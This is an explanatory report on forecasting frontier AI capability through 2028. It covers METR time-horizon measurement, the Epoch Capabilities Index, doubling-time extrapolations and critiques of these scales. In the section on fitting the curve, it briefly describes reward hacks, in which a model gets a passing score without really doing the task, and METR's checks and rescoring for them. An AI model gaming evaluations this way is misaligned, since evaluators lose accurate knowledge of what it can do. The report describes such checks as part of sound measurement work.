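# Expected AI capability gains over the next 12 to 18 months, and how to judge a model against its successors

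## Model generations, capability and the forecast period

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. At the end of 2026, frontier models are large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and images and can answer questions, write software and operate a computer through long sequences of steps. A successor is a later model, from the same developer or a rival, that replaces or overtakes an earlier one.

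OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. The forecast period ends 12 to 18 months after the time of writing, between December 2027 and June 2028. Any estimate of how much better frontier models will be by then, and of whether GPT-6.2 Astra will look primitive, depends on which models one compares and what one counts as better.

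### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results. This suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and is harder to apply where nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

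Then people inside the company start using the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), during prerelease testing Fable 5.2 helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Some of this internal use goes into building the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay.

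A model's release can come in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to business customers in its Daybreak access programme, Fox Business reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. By contrast, it released GPT-6.2 Astra to both paying subscribers and outside software developers on the same day, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

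The whole process takes months, and a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no news, gives a rough idea of how many. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* puts the cutoff at 18 May 2026 for a model that came out on 17 November, a lag of six months. (Later stages of training can continue after the cutoff, so this says little about when the model was finished.)

Developers release small upgrades between major launches. Within the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI released Astra in September, updated the cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 a few weeks later, and updated both to 6.2 in November, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. Counting generations is a poor way to measure progress because developers choose the version numbers, which don't correspond to a fixed amount of capability.

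### Which model is the current one?

"The current model" usually means the best publicly available model. Stronger ones may exist for two rather different reasons.

A developer may hold back some of a model's capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a request, an earlier Opus model answers it, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The public therefore gets an older model's answers to these requests, while organisations that Anthropic has vetted get the newest model's.

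Or the developer may not have released the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw results from unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times and attributed the difference to the newer models in its data. Outsiders cannot check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

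Nearly all published comparisons concern public models. METR publishes a measurement only once the model is public, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A forecast for December 2027 should specify whether it covers the best public model or the best model in existence, because the public one could be months behind.

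### The leading models in early December 2026

| Developer | For the hardest work | For everyday or faster work | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 (both) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2; Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 November 2026 (Fable and Mythos) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18 November 2026 (Neon) |

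OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects". Google reserves Carbon for the same kind of work, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a way to get frontier-level results at lower cost.

The cheaper models are close behind. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports figures from Google for the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Neon scores 61, Opus 5.5 scores 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57. Only two models, both larger and slower, score higher than Neon. The order also changes with the test, and Neon trails Opus 5.5 on two coding benchmarks.

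### The vocabulary of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The standard example is MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2020. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and that every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher, and a gap of a point or two in that range could be noise.

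Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked. A test that clearly distinguishes today's models may therefore not distinguish those available in June 2028.

A model's test score depends on its harness and on elicitation as well as on its ability. The harness is the software around the model that provides its tools and memory, handles long inputs and sets how often it may retry. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. METR, for instance, first tries each new model on a small practice set, picks a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the real test six times per task. A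 careless tester could get a lower score from the same model.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a skilled bookkeeper might take 20 minutes to sort a month's receipts and four hours to close a small firm's books for the quarter. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as the quarterly close, its 50% time horizon for bookkeeping is four hours. If it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks as short as sorting the receipts, its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. Both horizons refer to the bookkeeper's working time. The model may spend five minutes on a task, whether it succeeds or fails.

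METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it compares models with a competent person who doesn't know the project, much like a new hire. A model's success rate at its 50% horizon also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

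METR's older task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results for public models. The updated plot adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of six months is four times as large after 12 months and eight times as large after 18.

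The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It can place two models on one scale even when they have few tests in common. But unlike an hour of human work, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index.

### What "how much better?" can mean

People who ask how much better a successor is may want to know any of these things:

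1. Does it score higher on a common scale?
2. Does it do the same work at lower cost?
3. Does it do kinds of task that the older model could not do at all?

Developers tend to announce gains in capability and reductions in cost together. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score is modest, and the lower cost is probably the bigger change for a company that runs the model all day.

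Cost comparisons also need care, because list prices are only part of the cost. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Astra's input and output prices by 20%. That alone would reduce the cost to four fifths of what it was. For the cost to fall below a third, the model must also have used far fewer tokens, or made much more use of the discount for text it has already processed.

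A comparison between rival models is a starker example. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but OpenAI says Astra beat Fable on this benchmark by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also says Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

Published figures for Neon's savings differ. Google says Neon matches or exceeds Carbon while being 60% cheaper, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*, whereas Webtekno gives a saving of 32% per task at the default setting. Both may be correct if the 60% refers to the unit price and the 32% to the total cost of a task.

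The hardest capability gain to establish is that a model can do a new kind of task. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to produce something that boots on a laptop. The result is striking, but it is a single demonstration that the developer chose to publish. It would count as a new kind of task only if older models failed at it with the same harness and budget.

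Some apparent firsts are actually gains in speed. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step, and finished in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had already done this in 11 days. The newer run was nearly nine times as fast. Unless both runs had the same number of agents and the same computing budget, some of that speedup came from the harness rather than the model.

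### What "primitive" can mean

Calling a model primitive beside its successor is ambiguous in a similar way.

Calling a model "primitive" may mean that it sits far lower than its successors on a common scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours, a factor of 5,400 by Lee's calculation. Few people would object to calling GPT-2 primitive by that comparison. But the scale has no point that separates "behind" from "primitive", so anyone who uses the word this way should say how large a gap they mean.

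A lower score doesn't establish the much stronger claim that a model is no longer worth using for anything. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test that Anthropic ran, but Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks.

Withdrawal from sale doesn't establish it either. In April 2026 Gemini 3.1 had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which Lee describes as a harder replacement for MMLU. In November Google announced that it would discontinue Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had something else to offer, although the model had lost none of its abilities. Withdrawals also make later comparisons harder. When METR moved to a larger task set in January, it could not re-measure some older models because they were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

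"Primitive" may also mean that the model cannot do whole classes of task that its successor can. METR also left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of that exercise, because its harness is built for models that call on software tools and would have needed significant changes to work with them. Today's models have gaps too. For METR's November update, researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and found none of the designs useful. If a model of early 2028 produces designs that METR adopts, GPT-6.2 Astra would be primitive in this sense, however well it writes code, unless someone could get the same work out of it with a better harness.

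A model often fits one of these meanings but not another. It can score far behind on an index and still be the sensible choice for sorting email. It can also score only a few points below its successor and have no remaining use, because the successor costs less.

### Why 12 to 18 months is its own kind of forecast

Most well-known AI forecasts look much further ahead and concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work at human level. Those forecasts depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite an expert survey with median estimates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and they note that wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years. A forecast of time horizons or ECI scores for December 2027 depends much less on definitions. It can also be checked soon, which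 is valuable because Sarma and colleagues say the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from.

A good part of what will determine capability gains over the forecast period already exists. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so much of the hardware behind the models of early 2028 is already on order or under construction. Sarma and colleagues include trends in computing power among the inputs with predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics and investors' financial stakes. Some of the models are also in development, and Anthropic showed METR unreleased models in October.

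For a three-month forecast, this would nearly settle the matter, since the next release is probably in testing. It doesn't for a forecast of 12 to 18 months, because several releases fall within that period. If OpenAI kept to the 75 days that separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, it would make about five more releases within 12 months and seven within 18. Each could be a minor upgrade or a large jump, and the later ones will come partly from research that today's models help carry out.

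METR, which carried out an assessment inside Anthropic, reported on 5 November 2026 that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data, according to Infobae. It added that its understanding of such obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and that it had no confidence in the conclusion. Its 12-month outlook stops just short of the forecast period.

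## How models of different generations are put on one scale

GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out more than three and a half years apart, and it is hard to find one test that measures both. GPT-4 would score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge Astra, and Astra would score close to the maximum on a test where GPT-4 got about half the answers right. Either test would give only a lower bound on how much better Astra is. A common scale needs tasks that range widely in difficulty and a way to determine how difficult each one is.

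METR estimates the difficulty of tasks by timing people doing them, while Epoch AI infers the difficulty of benchmarks from the models' results. Epoch reasons that a benchmark must be hard if strong models do badly on it.

### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. METR says they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

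METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the result less than they would affect an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

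Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, and that models at the time almost never failed the shortest tasks. The paper explains that models seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

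### Fitting the curve

METR then runs the model on every task, up to a limit on time and tokens. Software and staff check the runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score of a suspicious run.

That leaves a long list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to it, which is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

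probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes counts as the same step as going from one hour to two hours. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the results, then finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

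An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time (invented) | Successes out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% |

The best-fitting curve crosses a 50% success rate at a task length of about an hour and 80% at about 15 minutes. Making a task four times as long cuts the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, to about a quarter. The odds are 4 at 15 minutes, 1 at one hour and 0.25 at four hours.

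A second invented model succeeds 17, 14, 10, 6 and 3 times on the same tasks. Its 50% horizon is also an hour, so the two models would look equal if compared only at 50%. But its curve is flatter, so its 80% horizon is between six and seven minutes, less than half the first model's.

A real model's lead over its predecessors can also depend on the success rate required. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, the model had a record 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

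Much work requires reliability above 80%, so a 99% horizon might be more useful. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring rule, for example, even a perfect model scores 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

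### Linking models that never took the same test

The ECI does without human times. Its method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses an item response model. Such a model estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together, from who scored what. The formula is close to METR's:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

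C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Both formulas subtract a difficulty from an ability and put the result through an S-shaped curve. In METR's formula, the difficulty is based on how long people take to do the task. In Epoch's, the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all fitted by computer to best reproduce a large table of published scores with many missing entries.

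The empty cells are the reason for the method. Here is a table of invented scores for three models and two exams:

| Model (invented) | Easy exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

The old and new models have no exam in common. For simplicity, both exams here have a slope of 0.1, and the easy exam's difficulty is set at 100. The old model scores 50% on the easy exam, so its capability is also 100. The middle model scores 88% on it, which by the formula puts its capability 20 points above the exam's difficulty, at 120. The middle model scores 12% on the hard exam, so that exam's difficulty is 20 points above the model's capability, at 140. The new model scores 50% on the hard exam, so its capability is also 140.

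The new model is 40 points above the old one, although nobody tested them on the same questions. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 2% on the hard exam and the new one about 98% on the easy exam.

The method is most vulnerable to errors in the middle model's scores, which link the two exams. If some questions from the easy exam had leaked into that model's training data and raised its score from 88% to 93%, the estimated distance between the old and new models would grow from 40 points to about 46, even though neither had changed. Scores near the top of an exam are especially risky to rely on, because a small change there corresponds to a large change in estimated capability. Such errors partly cancel out across many models and benchmarks, unless they are all in the same direction, which could happen if every developer trained its newest models towards the same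 few benchmarks.

### What one point is worth

A one-point lead on the ECI always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. With the slope of 0.1 from the example, the factor is about 1.1, which raises a 50% chance of success to 52.5% and a 95% chance to 95.5%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the factor would be larger.

Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. A model at 160 therefore isn't a third more capable than a model at 120. A single score also can't show where a model is strong. Of two models with equal scores, one might be much better at mathematics and the other at reading charts.

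*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay critical of both scales, cites a rough rule for converting ECI points into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so one point means tasks about 15% longer. The rule gives a feel for the index, but it describes past models, and neither method guarantees that it will hold for future ones.

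Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can know whether a five-point gain at the top of the index is as much progress as a five-point gain lower down. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, a one-unit difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale. Lewis holds that AI capability has no such scale. Every existing measure captures something related to capability but clearly different from it, so the true course of progress could look quite unlike the chart. Claims that a release was a "big leap", or that progress has hit a wall, need an interval scale to make sense.

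If Lewis is right, the order of the models still mostly holds, and so do concrete predictions, such as the score a model will get on a certain benchmark or the length of task it will complete half the time. But statements about how fast capability in general is growing would only be meaningful relative to the scale used to measure it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where results can be verified and developers have deliberately focused. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

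### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the faulty tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR then measured 14 models again. These are the 50% horizons of five of them, as METR published them in January:

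| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

(METR corrected a statistical mistake in its analysis that March, so its later figures for the same models differ somewhat.)

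The new figures generally fall inside the old margins of error, and METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance, with a small share due to new test software. But the older model's figure fell while the newer models' figures rose, which matters a lot for comparing generations. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones, so the measured ratio between the same two models more than doubled.

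The estimated pace of progress also increased. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set an improvement overall. That seems fair, though it means that any estimate of the doubling time depends on the tasks used.

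The additional long tasks improved precision. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the other 26 times are estimates.

### Running out of hard tasks

The improvement didn't last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Lee reports that METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

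This is because METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where success falls to 50% in order to locate it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were few failures from which to estimate the upper part of the curve. Suppose a third invented model succeeded 20, 19, 18, 17 and 15 times out of 20 at the five lengths in the earlier example, so that it passed most of even the 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be longer than 16 hours, but even the most careful fit couldn't show how much longer.

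Lee rightly concludes from this that the newer Opus was better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or an accident of measurement. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because it falls at shorter tasks. For Mythos Preview it was about four hours, according to the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

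People have estimated the capabilities of newer models by converting one scale into another. The same essay describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He extrapolated this figure rather than timing models on such tasks, and the range looks too narrow. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as a point on the ECI, the difference between 30 and 40 hours is only two points.

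### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its replacement for the overstretched task set on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues' title says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially on the new plot, which includes much longer tasks, but the results on open-ended tasks are much less clear.

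Longer tasks allow the scale to measure more capable models, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. A company can pay ten engineers to spend an hour each on a task. Paying ten of them to spend several weeks each is much more expensive, and some would give up or be called away before finishing. The longer the tasks become, the more the scale depends on experts' guesses about how long a person would need.

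The open-ended tasks test judgment, which AI research needs at least as much as it needs code. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review.

Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs that models produced a year ago as "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design could be above the bar and still be useless if the bar stands for minimum competence, since an organisation that specialises in designing evaluations will want more than that before it adopts one.

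A move from one verbal grade to the next within a year is evidence about how successive models compare. It can't be converted into a doubling time because the task has no measured human completion time, the grades have no fixed spacing, and an expert has to interpret each result. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed.

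No scale yet exists for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a 2028 model on the part of AI research where current models are weakest. A forecast in hours covers only the rest of AI research.

### How much do the human times matter?

The task lengths behind METR's curve are estimates, though the curve treats them as known. A length may be based on two or three people's times, or on a guess, and METR leaves out the attempts of people who failed.

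ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post of 29 November, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Its pseudonymous author let AI write practically all of the code, which is public. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- Counting the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.
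- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If one engineer finishes a task in two hours and three others give up, two hours understates how hard the task is. Accounting for the failed attempts gives the task a longer, fairer length, so a model that solves it gets more credit.

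It also makes sense that the doubling time barely moved. If all the human times are too short by a factor of two, so are all the horizons. Correcting them would raise GPT-4's horizon from 3.5 minutes to 7 and GPT-5's from 214 minutes to 428, but GPT-5's would still be 61 times as long. On a logarithmic chart, the line would move up but keep the same slope, and therefore the same doubling time. Comparisons between generations are therefore safer than statements such as "this model can do a 12-hour task".

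This reasoning fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data from METR. If they did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than the recorded times. Recent models would then be underrated, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

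The choice of tasks looks like the bigger problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 changed it by about 20% for models since 2023.

Another difficulty is that longer tasks may not be steadily harder for models. Suppose any model able to do the two-minute tasks could, more or less, do the 30-minute ones. A small gain in ability would then be enough to raise a model's horizon from two minutes to 30, which is nearly four doublings, and that growth would reflect the tasks rather than the model. This would be a concrete case of Lewis's complaint, since a doubling in one part of the scale need not equal a doubling in another.

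### Are they the right tasks?

None of this helps if the tasks are a poor sample of real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they are, and finds it hard to say what of substance the benchmark reveals. His first objection is that the tasks are contrived. He takes much of the evidence from METR's own paper, which lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, every task can be scored by a computer, which leaves less room for sensible value judgments. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake.

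His second objection is that METR's human times come from a very small and biased group of its staff's own peers. He also argues that METR has been less open about this than about the artificial tasks.

METR concedes much of the first objection in its published answers to common questions. It describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work and says that models did worse on the messier ones. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged models' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's usual work. Models do succeed less often on companies' own tasks, as OpenAI has found with its researchers' work.

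METR describes its people as experienced professionals, mostly from leading universities. That doesn't really answer the charge of bias, because such a group could well be faster than typical engineers. METR believes its times are too long, because the contractors lack the context of someone who knows the project. These two errors would push the times in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. But both affect the level of the horizons far more than their growth, unless they vary with the length of the task. Witkin's second objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the hours, but a weaker one to distrust the trend.

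The first objection is more serious for the trend, because growth on clean tasks might not carry over to other work. The best evidence against this is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons on other organisations' benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, 50% horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model works from what it sees on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

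These figures are from July 2025, and they make it unlikely that the growth is specific to METR's tasks. But a computer can score most of the benchmarks, which is the defect Witkin complains about, so the figures can't show that the growth extends to work without a scoring rule. METR's judgment tasks are too new to have a trend.

Witkin's argument holds against people who read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. Comparing a model with its successor is less demanding. The tasks need to stay the same and be hard enough that both models fail some of them. The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 stopped being hard enough in the spring of 2026.

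## Extending measured trends by 12 to 18 months

The simplest forecast assumes that a trend will continue. METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means that they have grown exponentially. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about both H₀ and T.

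### How fast has the horizon been doubling?

METR gave five doubling times in its January 2026 update alone. They differ in how far back the data go and which tasks the models attempted. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to each doubling time.

| Models released since | Tasks | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
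| 2019 | Original | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days | 3.6× | 6.9× |
| 2023 | Original | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days | 4.6× | 10× |
| 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days | 6.9× | 18× |
| 2024 | Original | 109 days (3.6 months) | not given | 10× | 32× |
| 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not given | 17× | 71× |

METR rounds the first doubling time to seven months, which gives slightly less growth, 3.3 times in 12 months and 5.9 times in 18. Newsroom America describes METR's original plot as a doubling every four months, which gives 8 times in 12 months and 23 times in 18.

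Over 18 months, the fastest rate in the table produces ten times as much growth as the slowest. Fitting the trend to a short window gives a better forecast if the pace of progress really changed in 2024, but a worse one if the last few models happened to do well, because a handful of models determines the whole slope.

The shorter windows may also overstate the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Outside that range, each doubling of human time added roughly the same amount of difficulty.

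The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o had one of about five or six, so the windows that begin in 2023 and 2024 both start inside this easy stretch. Some of the growth measured since then was therefore easier to achieve. But the pace didn't drop once models had left that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are thin evidence, but they suggest that the easy stretch doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

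### Where should the projection start?

The 50% horizon of the newest models is a poor starting point for extrapolation because the estimates are so imprecise. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the top. The uncertainty about where models stood in February 2026 is therefore about as large as the progress to be forecast.

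The 80% horizon is a better starting point. The newest one measured on the earlier tasks is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. METR's November plot covers newer models and much longer tasks, but the doubling times in the table come from the earlier tasks. Combining a starting point from one set of tasks with a slope from another would confuse progress with the effect of changing the tasks, which alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%.

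By the time of writing, this starting point is eight months old. A projection from it to the forecast period therefore covers 20 to 26 months. These are the 80% horizons that follow, if they double as fast as the 50% horizons (METR finds the two trends very similar):

| Doubling time | December 2026 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 9 hours | 34 hours | 66 hours |
| 131 days | 14 hours | 100 hours | 260 hours |
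| 109 days | 19 hours | 190 hours | 610 hours |
| 89 days | 27 hours | 460 hours | 1,900 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the December 2027 figures range from just under one week to more than 11. The June 2028 figures range from less than two weeks to almost a working year.

These hour figures are all for the kind of task METR tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can complete inside OpenAI and Google.

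### The same exercise with the ECI

According to Epoch AI's figures, the top ECI score has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year. If that continues, the top score will be 14 to 16 points higher after 12 months and 21 to 24 points higher after 18.

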